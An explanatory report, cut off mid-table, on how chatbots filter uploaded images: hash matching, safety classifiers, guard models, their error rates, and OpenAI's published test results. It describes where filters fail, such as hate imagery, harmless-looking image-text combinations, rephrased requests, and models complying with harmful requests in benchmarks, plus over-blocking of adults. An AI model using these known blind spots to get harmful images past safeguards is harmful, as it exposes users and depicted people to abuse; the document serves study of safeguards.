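# Safety filtering of uploaded images in chatbots, and how filter failures reach the output

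## What happens to an image sent to a chatbot

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok accept pictures as well as text. A user can attach a photo and ask what it shows, or ask for an edited version or a new picture based on it. The attached image or file is called an upload. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that people create 4 billion images a week with the company's products, including images made from words alone and images made from uploads.

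Some people ask chatbots for pictures that the developers forbid, such as sexual images of a real person. Developers therefore place automated checks at several points between the user's upload and the chatbot's reply. All of these checks make mistakes, and the consequences depend on where in the process the mistake happens.

### One photo, from attachment to reply

Suppose a user attaches a square photo of a dog on a beach, 2,048 pixels on each side, and asks for a sunset sky.

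The file has to be in a format the service can open. For ChatGPT, OpenAI lists PNG, JPEG and non-animated GIF. Software then decodes the file into a grid of pixels and, in many cases, shrinks it. According to OpenAI's programming guide for its API (the interface through which other software sends requests to a model), the service covers an image sent to its recent models with patches of 32 by 32 pixels. It then converts the patches into tokens, the units in which a language model receives all its input. The dog photo needs 64 × 64 = 4,096 patches. GPT-6 Astra's "high" detail setting allows only 2,500, so the service shrinks the photo to 1,600 by 1,600 pixels, or 50 × 50 patches. The "low" setting would shrink it to fit within 512 by 512 pixels, and the default setting would keep it at full size.

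Any detail lost in resizing never reaches the model. OpenAI also warns that its models may misinterpret rotated pictures and small text, and that they do not process the file's original name or its metadata (the date, place and camera information stored with a photo). Naming a file dog.jpg therefore does not help the model recognize a dog in it.

The chat model and the first checks come next, in an order that varies between products. The chat model reads the photo together with the request. It cannot paint a sunset by writing text, so it calls an image generator, a separate model that it uses as a tool. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, the developer's description of the model's risks and safety tests, ChatGPT checks the request before it reaches the generator, then checks the text and the photo after the call but before the generator produces anything.

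According to OpenAI's *Image generation* guide, the chat model also chooses whether to edit a picture already in the conversation or make a new one, unless the programmer fixes the choice in advance. If the programmer requires an edit and the conversation contains no image, the call returns an error. If the programmer leaves the choice open, a request worded as an edit could in principle produce an entirely new picture.

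The generator produces a picture of the beach at sunset. The picture goes through a last check, and the user sees it if it passes. If the user then asks for a boat on the horizon, that picture becomes the input for the next round.

### Three uses of an upload

A user can ask a chatbot to edit a photo (for example, to change the sky), describe it, or use it as a reference. Harmful output means something different in each case.

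When a chatbot describes an uploaded image, its output is text, so any harm comes from the words. A photo of laboratory equipment might lead it to give dangerous instructions, or a picture of a stranger might lead it to write abuse. Mistakes can also do harm. OpenAI tells developers that its models are unsuitable for interpreting CT scans and that people should not rely on them for medical advice. A wrong reading of a scan breaks no content policy, so a check for forbidden content would not flag it.

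When a chatbot edits an image, the result keeps much of the upload. The edit can introduce harm, as when someone turns an ordinary photo of a real person into a sexual one. It can also pass on harm that was already in the upload, as when a user attaches a violent photo and asks only for better brightness. This second request is a neutral edit, meaning that nothing in its wording points to harm. In *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, a study of image-editing systems, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that the violent content already exists and that brightening it may create no new harm. However, a better-looking copy may help the content spread. They count a refusal in a system's favour but call the matter debatable.

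When an upload serves as a reference, it supplies part of the new picture, such as a face, a product or the layout of a sketch, and the model generates the rest. The typical harm is a fabricated scene that shows a real person in a place they never visited, doing something they never did. OpenAI's system card for Images 2.5 identifies more convincing deepfakes (realistic fakes of real people, places or events) as the new danger that comes with greater realism.

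The distinction between editing an uploaded image and using it as a reference is loose. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) groups both under "image-to-image transformation", in which the model takes one or more images and produces a related or modified image.

### The checks and their errors

A safety classifier is a model that scores text or an image against a content policy, so that a system can allow or block it. For the dog photo, a working classifier would return very low scores for violence and sexual content, and the system would allow the photo. Scores alone don't block anything. For example, OpenAI offers programmers a moderation model that can score both the input and output of a request, but the chat model still generates its reply, and the programmer has to check the scores before showing that reply to anyone.

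Input moderation checks the prompt and the upload before the system generates anything. A service that rejects a photo of a graphic injury as soon as a user attaches it is using input moderation. Any check at this stage is also an upstream filter.

Output moderation checks the generated image or text before the user sees it. For example, if someone asks for a picture of a crowded beach, the generator might include a naked bather. The prompt is innocent, so only a check on the result can catch this.

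Filters on the prompt and on the finished image do not always check for the same things. Google publishes the codes its cloud image service returns when a filter intervenes. Violence has separate codes for the prompt and the finished image. Vulgar language and personal information, such as a home address, have codes only for the prompt, while a person or face that the settings do not permit has a code only for the finished image.

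A missed detection, or false negative, happens when a classifier lets violating content through, for example by mistaking a real wound for stage make-up. Even small error rates add up across billions of images. At a hypothetical rate of one in a million, 4,000 of OpenAI's 4 billion weekly images would be harmful pictures that every check had missed.

Over-blocking is the opposite error, the refusal of a harmless request or upload (a false positive). For example, according to OpenAI's 2025 addendum, the company did not allow edits to realistic photos of children at the time, so it ran a classifier on uploads to find them. OpenAI acknowledged that the classifier could mistake a young-looking adult for a child, but tuned it to label doubtful cases as children so that it would miss fewer of them. Some adults would therefore have been unable to edit photos of themselves.

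### A refusal and a filter

A chatbot can turn a request down in two quite different ways, and users often cannot tell which one they have met.

The model may refuse a request because its training has made it likely to decline requests of that kind. It generates the refusal by the same process as any other reply. A filter is separate software around the model. It can stop a request that the model would have carried out, or withhold a picture that the generator has already made.

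According to Google's documentation, its cloud service returns a model's refusal as ordinary text and marks the reply as having finished normally. If a filter blocks content, the service instead returns a reason, with separate signals for a blocked prompt and a blocked image. Programmers using the Gemini API can adjust filters for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit material and dangerous content, according to Google's *Safety settings* page. These filters are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models because Google considers the model's own behaviour sufficient for most uses. With them off, the model may still refuse a request, and programmers cannot remove the protections against content that endangers children.

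In *API Issue*, a complaint on OpenAI's developer forum, a user describes requesting six images through the API and receiving none. The error message listed the stage of the block as "output" and the category as "sexual", which means the filter blocked generated material, not the request. The user considered this over-blocking and reported that ChatGPT accepted what the API rejected. This is one person's account, and an outsider cannot judge whether the filter was wrong because the images never appeared.

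The same company's image generation may behave differently depending on what surrounds it, which matters when interpreting tests of these products. Yang and colleagues therefore use the word "system" for the whole deployed product, which may include the model, the safety filters and the software that connects them to the user. Someone testing the system from outside may see an edited picture, a refusal, or a technical error such as a timeout, which gives no evidence about safety. A returned picture does not prove a missed detection either, because the system may have accepted a bad request and still produced something harmless.

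### What the policies forbid

Classifiers need a policy to score against, and the large developers' policies overlap considerably. Yang and colleagues compared the rules of OpenAI, Google and Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, using eleven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking content, illegal activity, deception, political content, health and spam. All three sets of rules explicitly prohibit hate, violence, sexual content, deception, illegal activity and spam. The Qwen terms do not address self-harm or health, and only OpenAI's rules explicitly cover political content. OpenAI's rules cover all eleven categories, partly because the list comes from a content policy that OpenAI published in 2022. Google's rules also specifically name child sexual abuse, violent extremism and non-consensual intimate imagery, meaning sexual pictures of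 people who did not agree to them.

### Why uploads changed the problem

In a system that only turns text into pictures, the prompt is the only input to check before generation starts. It contains the user's whole request, so a filter that interprets the prompt accurately has most of the information it needs.

An uploaded image complicates filtering because the system then has two inputs to check. Yang and colleagues write the task as R = S(I, T), where R is the response that system S gives to an image I and an instruction T. Either input can be a problem on its own. The photo may show something the policy forbids, whatever the user wants done with it, and a request to add gore is a problem even when the photo is of a garden.

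Requests are harder to judge when the harm depends on the image and the text together. "Improve the image quality" is a sensible request for the dog on the beach but a doubtful one for a photo of an assault. A crude text check might block "Mask the violent part" because it mentions violence, yet the result would be less harmful than the upload. A request to put the person in the picture into a prison uniform only adds a costume if the person is a cartoon character, but it could turn an innocent photo of the user's neighbour into a false accusation.

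An editing system therefore has to judge the picture, the instruction and the two together. Yang and colleagues argue that existing safety mechanisms were developed around text and largely overlook the picture. If they are right, the joint judgment is also less reliable, because a system that misreads the photo judges the instruction against the wrong facts. It may mistake the assault for a street scene, and then the request to improve the quality looks as ordinary as it did for the dog.

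If the first check misses a harmful image, the chat model may still refuse the request, and output moderation can still examine the finished picture. How much protection these later checks add depends on whether they fail on the same material as the first. In ChatGPT Images 2.5, for instance, OpenAI uses one safety model to check both the images that go into the generator and the image that comes out. The second check may catch what the first missed, particularly if the edit has made the harm more obvious, but it may also repeat the mistake.

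## How classifiers judge an image, and how often they err

The type of tool used in a check partly determines whether it catches a harmful upload. Hash matching compares the picture with a list of known images. A trained classifier assigns the picture scores, and a guard model applies a written policy to the picture. A service can run all three on the same upload.

### Matching known images

Hash matching finds copies of pictures already identified as illegal, above all child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Software reduces each picture to a short code, called a hash or fingerprint, and checks it against a list. It uses a perceptual hash, which reflects how the picture looks, so two versions of one photo get nearly the same code. An ordinary file hash would be of little use because it changes completely when someone saves the photo at a different size. According to OpenAI's *Build with child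 safety in mind*, a guide for programmers, this kind of matching helps identify known material even after someone has resized or compressed it.

A service needs software that computes the fingerprints, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA or Meta's PDQ, and a list of known fingerprints to compare them with. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives reports of such material in the United States, provides such a list. Because the list holds only fingerprints, a service can check uploads without possessing the illegal pictures.

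A picture that nobody has reported is not on any list, so the comparison finds no match for a new abusive image, whether photographed or generated, just as it finds none for a harmless one.

OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) says the company compares uploads with material that its own child safety team has flagged and with a library from Thorn, an organization that builds child-protection tools. The company also runs Thorn's classifier on uploads to find material that no list contains. According to Hive's *CSAM Detection*, the documentation for a commercial classifier made with Thorn, the software converts the picture into a list of numbers, deletes the original, and calculates a confidence between 0 and 1 that the picture shows abuse.

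When OpenAI's team finds CSAM, it reports the case to NCMEC and bans the account. Some of these users had uploaded abuse images and asked ChatGPT to describe them in detail. Human experts review content only after a classifier has flagged it, so an upload the classifiers miss does not reach them by this route. OpenAI also said in a letter to a US senator that it checks all image uploads against the hash list of NCMEC's Take It Down program, although some customers can qualify for an exemption.

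Nobody outside OpenAI can easily measure how much these filters miss. US law forbids possessing or creating child sexual abuse material, and OpenAI points out that this rules out testing its models with such material, even if it is simulated.

### Scores and thresholds

A trained classifier can flag a picture that nobody has seen before. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a common design in which a large general-purpose image model converts the pixels into numerical features, and a much smaller component, trained on pictures with human labels, converts those features into a verdict. The classifier can flag a new photo of a stabbing if the photo shares enough features with training pictures that people labelled violent.

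OpenAI's moderation model, which programmers use through a free service called the moderation endpoint, is a classifier of this general kind. For each category, it returns a score between 0 and 1 and a yes-or-no flag. In the documentation's example, a frame from a war film scores above 0.8 for violence. The score reflects the model's confidence that the category applies, not the severity of the content, so a sharp photo of a nosebleed could score higher than a blurred one of a killing.

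The endpoint checks images for violence, self-harm and sexual content. Its categories for hate, harassment, illicit advice and sexual content involving minors cover only text, and a picture sent without text scores 0 in all of them. A 0 for hate therefore doesn't show that the picture contains none, though a programmer might easily read it that way. The reply does include a field listing which kinds of input each score covers. OpenAI directs developers to dedicated tools for CSAM.

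The endpoint is also older than the chat models it often accompanies. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* introduced it in September 2024 as a model based on GPT-4o. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading it and warns that programmers may then have to recalibrate any rules they built on its scores.

Those rules are usually thresholds. A photo-sharing site might block every picture that scores above 0.5 for violence, while a news archive might block only those that score 0.9 or higher.

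### A million uploads

Suppose users upload 1,000,000 images, and 1,000 of them (0.1%) violate the policy. The classifier catches 95% of the violating images and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. These numbers are invented, but they would describe a good classifier.

If 1,000 of one million uploaded images violate the policy, a classifier that detects 95% of violating images and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones will catch 950 violating images and miss 50. It will also block 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless images, so only 8.7% of the 10,940 images it blocks will violate the policy.

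Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The middle row of the table shows the classifier just described. The other rows show the same classifier at a lower and a higher threshold, using assumed but plausible error rates.

| Threshold | Violating images caught | Violating images missed | Harmless images blocked | Share of blocked images that violate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
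| 0.3 | 990 | 10 | 49,950 | 1.9% |
| 0.5 | 950 | 50 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 0.8 | 800 | 200 | 999 | 44% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 catches 40 more violating images but also blocks about 40,000 more harmless ones. Many people would accept that trade-off for images of child abuse, but probably not for mild gore.

A service can also use two thresholds, automatically blocking images that score above 0.8 and sending those between 0.5 and 0.8 to human reviewers. The reviewers would then receive 150 violating images and 8,991 harmless ones.

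Researchers usually report recall, the share of violating images that the classifier catches (95% here), and precision, the share of flagged images that are real violations (8.7%). The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) and runs from 0 to 1. Here it is only 0.16.

The same classifier would score far better on a typical test set. Google's *ShieldGemma model card* reports that the company tested ShieldGemma 2, its image safety model, on about 500 images per policy. In the sexual-content set, 39% of the images violated the policy. On a set with that mix, the invented classifier would reach a precision of 98% and an F1 of 0.97 with the same error rates. A high F1 on a test set is therefore a poor guide to how many harmless users a filter will block in daily use, where violations are rare.

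### Guard models

A guard model is a vision-language model, the same kind of system as the chat model, trained to check content. It takes in the picture, usually with a written policy and sometimes with the surrounding conversation, and generates a verdict as text. According to NVIDIA's *Llama-Guard-4-12B Overview*, Meta's Llama Guard 4 labels content as safe or unsafe and lists the categories that unsafe content violates. Developers can still apply a threshold to the probability that the model assigns to the word "unsafe".

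Guard models are easier to adapt than ordinary classifiers. To forbid pictures of gambling, the developer of an ordinary classifier has to collect gambling pictures and retrain it, whereas a guard model, in principle, needs only a new paragraph in its policy. The wording of the instructions also affects the results. When Qu and colleagues asked GPT-4V, OpenAI's first GPT-4 model with image input, only to classify pictures as safe or unsafe, its F1 was 0.61. It rose to 0.68 when they included a definition of the category, and to 0.71 when they also told the model to set aside its own idea of unsafe images.

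Guard models still make many mistakes. The Llama Guard 4 model card hosted by NVIDIA reports 41% recall and a 9% false-positive rate for single-image conversations on Meta's own test set. At those rates, a filter on the million uploads above would catch 410 violating images, miss 590 and flag 89,910 harmless ones. These counts are only a rough illustration because Meta measured how well the model judged chatbot replies and averaged the results over thirteen categories.

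Scores also depend heavily on the test set. Meta's model card gives Llama Guard 4 an F1 score of 38% on single images, about eight points above its predecessor, Llama Guard 3 Vision. But the predecessor had scored between 0.70 and 0.99 in every category on an earlier in-house test, whose results Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 11B Vision* reproduces. In that test, it had lower recall and more false alarms on users' prompts than on chatbot replies, and the explanation given is ambiguity. This weakness matters for upstream filters, which see only the prompt and the upload.

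### Why hate is harder to detect than nudity

*UnsafeBench* is the usual starting point for comparing image classifiers, though the models it tested are now old. Qu and colleagues collected real photos from a public web dataset and AI-generated pictures from an online gallery. Three of the researchers labelled the pictures using OpenAI's eleven categories. Removing unclear pictures left 10,146, of which 4,048 were unsafe. They tested five conventional classifiers and three vision-language models.

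GPT-4V did best overall, with an F1 of 0.71. It scored 0.85 on sexual content and 0.84 on shocking content but only 0.42 on hate. No classifier exceeded 0.53 on hate, and the five that covered it averaged about 0.35.

In the hate category, GPT-4V missed 14% of the hateful images and wrongly flagged 43% of the harmless ones. Q16, a much smaller classifier, missed 31% and wrongly flagged 17%. Both models missed the same 58 hateful images, so running the two in sequence would not have caught them. These included some with neo-Nazi tattoos and an antisemitic caricature that is common in memes.

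Nudity is easier to detect partly because skin and body shape fill much of the picture and look similar from one photo to the next. Developers have also put more work into detecting it; seven of the eight classifiers covered sexual content. A hateful symbol may take up a tiny part of a picture, and its meaning depends on context. For example, a swastika can appear on a Hindu temple, in a history textbook or on a neo-Nazi's arm.

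The evidence needed to judge whether an image is deceptive may lie outside the image. A photo of two politicians shaking hands looks the same whether or not they ever met. GPT-4V scored 0.78 on political content, but recognizing that an image is about politics is much easier than knowing whether it misleads.

The gap has narrowed only a little. In March 2026, *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan et al., 2026) tested a new guard model on *UnsafeBench*, where it scored 0.89 on sexual content, 0.67 on deception and 0.51 on hate. The text around an image may help more than a better image model. Llama Guard 3 Vision scored 0.89 on hate in Meta's earlier test, where it was also given the chatbot's reply.

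People also disagree about these pictures. Qu and colleagues found moderate agreement among their annotators, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the "errors" in the study are therefore images that reasonable people would judge differently, and no classifier could score close to 1 on labels like these without copying the annotators' quirks.

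GPT-4V's F1 score for deception was 0.83 on real photos and 0.42 on AI-generated images. Several classifiers trained only on photographs also did worse on generated images. This matters for output moderation, which checks only generated images. Deliberate alterations to an image can also mislead classifiers, and in this study the conventional classifiers were more vulnerable than the vision-language models.

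### New pictures and new rules

A classifier can detect only what it has learned or what its policy describes. *SafeVision* (Xu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested older classifiers on six collections, each of one kind of unsafe image. NudeNet, a nudity detector, scored 44% on sexual images and 0% on the other five collections. A commercial service from Microsoft scored 88% on sexual images and 0% on weapons, cigarettes and gunmen.

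Xu and colleagues' guard model, SafeVision, takes a written policy as part of its input and can return either a label alone or a label with an explanation. With explanations, it needs about 0.3 seconds per image, compared with 5 seconds for GPT-4o. The table gives the accuracy of both models on three test sets, the first two of which Xu and colleagues built themselves.

| Test set | SafeVision | GPT-4o |
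|---|---|---|
| VisionHarm-T | 92.0% | 83.4% |
| VisionHarm-C | 91.3% | 75.8% |
| *UnsafeBench* | 71.4% | 70.3% |

SafeVision's lead almost disappears on the set that other researchers built. One likely reason is that Xu and colleagues kept a harmful image in VisionHarm-T only if four vision-language models all agreed on its category, which removes the doubtful cases that a filter has trouble with in practice. This explanation does not cover VisionHarm-C, which they labelled by hand. When given a definition and a few written examples, SafeVision handled eight new categories, such as gambling and bullying, about as well as general-purpose models did.

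Piao and colleagues studied what happens when the rules change. They took unsafe pictures and used an image editor to change only the offending part, for instance turning a weapon into a camera, which produced 62 pairs of nearly identical images. People then labelled every image under five policies, ranging from one that allows everything to one that forbids even a kiss.

A model that follows the policy should change its verdicts when the policy changes, but most models did this poorly. Llama Guard scored 100 out of 100 under the policy that allows everything and 0 under three of the other four, the pattern expected from a model that calls almost every picture safe. Another guard model, QwenGuard, rejected a picture of a handgun in a museum display even though the policy explicitly allowed educational displays.

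QwenGuard scored 84.6 on the test set from its own training data, but only 43.6 on *UnsafeBench* and 32.8 on the edited pairs. An ordinary Qwen model without guard training scored 48.7 on the same pairs. Learning one policy thoroughly seems to have made QwenGuard worse at applying others. The best model that Piao and colleagues trained scored 49.4 on the pairs, but with only 62 pairs, its small lead over the ordinary Qwen model means little.

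A larger study, *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), used 2,000 combinations of image and policy and also found that existing guards were unreliable when the policy changed. It reports that guards improved substantially when trained on matched cases, in which one policy blocks an image and another allows it.

A guard model that has learned a developer's old policy may keep applying it after the written policy changes. It may reject photo edits that the developer now allows, or let through images that the developer now forbids.

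### When a harmless picture and a harmless question are harmful together

Suppose a user uploads a photo of a bottle of bleach and a bottle of ammonia cleaner, and asks how much of each to mix for a stronger effect. The photo is harmless by itself, and questions about mixing cleaning products are common. But mixing these two releases toxic gas, so a chatbot that gives the amounts could injure someone.

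Separate checks of the image and the text cannot catch this. The system gives the image a score s(I) and the text a score s(T), and blocks the request if either score exceeds a threshold t. Here both scores are close to 0. The system would need a joint score s(I, T) from a model that receives the photo and the question together and has learned what the two liquids do.

*HoliSafe* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tests such combinations with 1,796 images and 4,031 pairs of an image and a request. Some pairs are harmless. In the others, the image, the request or both are harmful, or the harm arises only from the combination. GPT-4o wrote the requests. The researchers gave the pairs to 21 models, and other AI models judged whether each reply went along with something harmful. The table shows how often three commercial models from 2024 did so, as judged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

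| Image and request | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both harmful | 4.9% | 8.4% | 31.1% |
| Only the request harmful | 8.3% | 15.0% | 34.9% |
| Only the image harmful | 41.1% | 44.0% | 64.9% |
| Harmful only in combination | 28.8% | 46.5% | 79.0% |

All three models did much better when the request itself was harmful. Lee and colleagues suggest that safety training on text carries over to these models, but that the component that processes images never received comparable training. The percentages depend on the judge. GPT-4o's average over the four rows was 28.5% with Claude as the judge and 42.4% with GPT-4o as the judge, though the ranking of the broad groups of models stayed the same.

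The last row is open to a more serious doubt. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026) examined 573 *HoliSafe* pairs that share an image and found that models could rank them by risk about as well from the request alone as from the request and the image. The wording of the supposedly harmless requests apparently reveals part of the answer. The 2024 models did comply with many harmful requests, but in some of those cases they may have simply missed suspicious wording rather than failed to combine image and text.

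Lee and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by adding to the chat model a small classifier that works on the model's own representation of the image, and training the two together. One open model's average rate of harmful replies fell from 79.1% to 8.8%. The training examples came from the same collection as the test examples, so the improvement on unfamiliar material could be smaller.

### From a classifier to a product

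In all these studies, researchers gave labelled examples directly to a model whose settings they knew. A deployed chatbot is harder to assess because the developer may use a different classifier with an unpublished threshold, shrink the photo before the check, and rely on the chat model to refuse some of what the filter lets through. None of the studies tested the safety model that OpenAI uses in ChatGPT Images 2.5, for example.

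Later checks may catch what a weak classifier misses, and a classifier that scores 95% in a study may do worse in a product, where users can rephrase a refused request and try again. Tests of whole systems, such as those Yang and colleagues ran on image editors, account for both effects, but when a harmful picture comes out, the tester usually can't tell which check let it through.

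## What developers say about their filters and their test results

A developer can run each of its checks separately and count what gets through. OpenAI publishes some of these counts in its system cards. Google describes one image service's filters in detail but gives no error rates, and xAI's model cards contain no test results for generated images. All the figures below come from companies testing their own products.

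### The checks in ChatGPT Images 2.5

OpenAI's system card of 8 September 2026 covers two image models, GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst and GPT-Image-2.5-Flare, and lists four kinds of check. A user might upload a portrait of a colleague and ask ChatGPT to show the colleague under arrest.

1. Before the request reaches the image generator, a language model compares it with OpenAI's policies. If the request breaks them, ChatGPT refuses. OpenAI does not specify whether this model sees the portrait as well as the words.
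2. Image classifiers examine the upload. An ordinary portrait would pass.
3. A further check considers the picture and the prompt together and looks for what OpenAI calls "malicious edits". It has the best chance of stopping the arrest picture before generation, because the harm comes from the combination of portrait and request.
4. After generation, the system checks the finished picture before the user sees it.

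OpenAI calls the first check an "upstream refusal" and all later checks "downstream blocking", which can be confusing because the later checks include those on the upload. "Downstream" here means after the request has reached the image system. The checks on the upload still run before the generator produces anything, so they are input moderation, and only the fourth check is output moderation.

One model does much of this checking. OpenAI calls it a safety reasoning model and says it is multimodal (it takes in both images and text) and trained to reason about a prompt's intent and about content policies. It checks all the text and images that go into the generator, and then the image that comes out. OpenAI's summary lists the image classifiers and the joint analysis as separate layers, but its fuller description mentions only this one model at that stage. The last three of the four checks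 may therefore all use the same model, which would make them less independent than the list suggests.

The safety reasoning model also enforces a policy against pictures that could help someone cause biological harm, such as an infographic on making a toxin. The policy is a precaution, since neither 2.5 model reached OpenAI's threshold for high biological risk. OpenAI says the model's recall and precision on such pictures are comparable to those of its text-based system, but publishes neither number. Automated systems and human reviewers check conversations afterwards for signs of biological misuse, and OpenAI sometimes suspends accounts as a result.

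### How the checks changed between 2024 and 2026

The idea of judging an upload and a prompt together is older than ChatGPT's image generator. OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024) describes a video generator that could animate an uploaded photo. For a few topics, including deceptive content, OpenAI gave a customized GPT model the upload, the prompt and the output in a single call to detect forbidden combinations. Making a video takes several seconds, which left time for a slower and more precise check.

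Between September and December 2024, outside testers in nine countries used Sora to produce more than 15,000 generations, some from uploaded pictures and videos. OpenAI says this testing "revealed gaps in input and output filtering", which it wanted to close before release. The testers also showed that Sora needed stronger classifiers to keep harmless uploads from becoming erotic, violent or deepfake videos. OpenAI does not report how often either kind of failure occurred before or after the fixes.

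When OpenAI added GPT-4o image generation to ChatGPT in March 2025, it described three defences. The chat model could refuse to call the generator. Text and image classifiers could block the prompt after the call. Classifiers for child sexual abuse material and a reasoning model could block the finished picture. OpenAI mentions the reasoning model only at this last stage, and does not describe any step that analyses the upload and prompt together.

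OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (September 2025) describes much the same arrangement for video. Classifiers blocked prompts, and a reasoning model checked the output in case someone had got past them. Because Sora 2 also generated sound, the system scanned audio transcripts as well as video frames.

By April 2026 the reasoning model had begun checking the text and images going into the generator as well as the result, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026). The change may have come a few months earlier, because OpenAI says the safety system of Images 2.0 has the same foundations as that of Images 1.5, which it announced in December 2025 in *The new ChatGPT Images is here* (2025).

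OpenAI first named joint analysis of the upload and the text as a check in ChatGPT's image system in September, with Images 2.5, nearly two years after Sora. In April it had written that the reasoning model was trained to reason about content policies, and in September it added the intent of the prompt. These are only the dates of the documents, and the Images 2.0 model may already have analyzed the upload and the text together, since it received both.

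### Rules for photos of children and real people

The first public version of Sora was for adults only, and it rejected any request to animate a picture of someone under 18. OpenAI let only some users upload pictures of people. It also set stricter thresholds for nudity and suggestive content when a request included an upload.

Sora's rules about children depend on a classifier that recognizes them in pictures. The classifier missed 34 of 1,589 realistic pictures of children (2.1%) and wrongly flagged 36 of 1,370 realistic pictures of adults. It also flagged 323 of 1,050 pictures of fictitious children, such as cartoon characters, although the rules allowed those.

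The 2025 ban on editing realistic photos of children depended on a similar classifier, which sorted uploads into three groups: no realistic person, a realistic adult, or a realistic child. A family photo with both adults and children counted as a child. OpenAI reports that the classifier found 97% of the realistic children in a test on nearly 4,000 images. Because OpenAI chose to treat doubtful cases as children, the classifier recognized only 78% of the realistic adults as adults in the same test, and one in five of the images it labelled as a realistic child belonged to another group.

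These two tests are the closest thing in OpenAI's image and video system cards to an error rate for uploads alone. They measure whether a classifier can recognize a child, not how well it detects violent or hateful photos.

The rules for depicting adults have varied by product. With GPT-4o, users could edit photos of real adults and generate images of adult public figures from a name, as long as the result broke no other rule. Public figures could opt out. OpenAI's earlier DALL·E generators had tried to block public figures altogether. When Sora 2 launched, OpenAI restricted uploads showing a realistic person and blocked videos of real people, except users who had agreed to appear through a feature called cameo. If a classifier detected a possible minor in an upload, the system applied tighter thresholds to whatever the user made from it.

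The two 2026 cards for ChatGPT Images contain no rule on uploaded photos of children, so it is unclear whether the 2025 ban still applies. OpenAI mentions several sets of tests for high-risk categories involving minors but gives no results. Both cards state that OpenAI's policies forbid deepfakes, but do not specify which edits to an ordinary photo of an adult are acceptable.

### What the Images 2.5 tests found

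OpenAI tested the whole system with prompts it wrote to produce forbidden pictures. With the Sunburst model, 77.0% of prompts led to a harmless picture, 21.9% to a block and 1.09% to a picture that broke the policy. The figures for Images 2.0 were 75.2%, 23.1% and 1.64%.

The table gives Sunburst's results by category. The last column is calculated from OpenAI's figures by dividing the number of blocked attempts by the total of blocked attempts and unsafe pictures shown.

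| Category | Harmless picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown | Blocked ÷ (blocked + shown) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 95% |
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 99% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% | 97% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 96% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% | 100% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% | 95% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% | 96% |
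| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% | 94% |
| Wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 78% |
| Other | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% | 94% |

The results for sexual content and wrongdoing differ most. The system blocked almost nine in ten of the sexual prompts, and very few unsafe pictures got through. Most of the wrongdoing prompts led to harmless pictures, but the system blocked only about four in five of the rest. OpenAI does not explain the difference, but one plausible reason is that a diagram that helps someone commit a crime can look much like any other diagram.

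The ratio in the last column only approximates the catch rate, or recall. Calculating the true rate requires the number of harmful pictures that the system would have produced without its filters. When a check stops a request before generation, no picture exists, and the ratio counts the request as a successful catch even though some of these requests would have led to something harmless.

How much this matters depends on the category. The wrongdoing percentages fit a set of 245 prompts, of which the system blocked 25 and answered 7 with an unsafe picture. If 10 of the 25 blocked prompts would have produced harmless pictures anyway, the true catch rate would be 15 out of 22, or 68%. A similar correction would barely change the result in the sexual category, where blocks far outnumber failures. Errors by the automated grader could raise or lower either figure.

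Comparisons between models also call for caution because the samples are small. OpenAI does not publish the number of prompts in each category, but the extremism percentages are consistent with 39 prompts. If so, the drop from 2.56% unsafe pictures with Images 2.0 to none with Sunburst would be a difference of one picture. The figures for the sexual category are consistent with 193 prompts and a drop from four unsafe pictures to one.

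OpenAI compared the models with McNemar's test, which counts only the prompts on which two systems had different outcomes. In the sexual category, the split most favourable to Sunburst is three prompts on which Images 2.0 failed and Sunburst did not. If the two systems were equally good, chance would produce a split this uneven a quarter of the time (p = 0.25). None of the differences in unsafe pictures met the usual standard of p < 0.05, including the overall fall from 1.64% to 1.09%. The test therefore doesn't establish that Images 2.5 is safer than its predecessor, though it may be.

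Two overall changes did meet the standard. Sunburst produced harmless pictures more often than Images 2.0, and the system blocked fewer attempts. The published figures could mean that the generator became better at turning a bad request into an acceptable picture, or that the filters stopped blocking some requests that would have turned out harmless.

The share of unsafe pictures in everyday use is probably far lower than 1.09%, because OpenAI chose prompts that were more likely than usual to produce them. But the prompts were fixed in advance, so the test doesn't cover a determined person who changes a request after each refusal.

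The larger problem for anyone interested in uploads is that the tables combine requests that include an upload with requests made in words alone. The only hint of uploads is in a footnote, which lists "image-based requests" under the "other" category, alongside religious satire, compromising pictures of real people and attempts to get round the safeguards. The tables also count a refused request, a rejected upload and a withheld picture as the same outcome. Readers therefore cannot work out how often the system misses a harmful upload, or how it responds when a user asks it to restore a photo that is not attached.

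### A direct measurement of missed pictures

Five months earlier, OpenAI had published a better measurement of its filters. For Images 2.0, it let the generator make a picture for every adversarial prompt and had an automated grader judge each picture ten times. It then tested whether the prompt check and the finished-picture check would each have caught the pictures that broke the policy.

OpenAI did this for the standard mode and for a "thinking" mode, in which the system reasons about the request and can search the web before it generates an image. Thinking mode produced so few forbidden pictures that OpenAI ran the prompts more than once.

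| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
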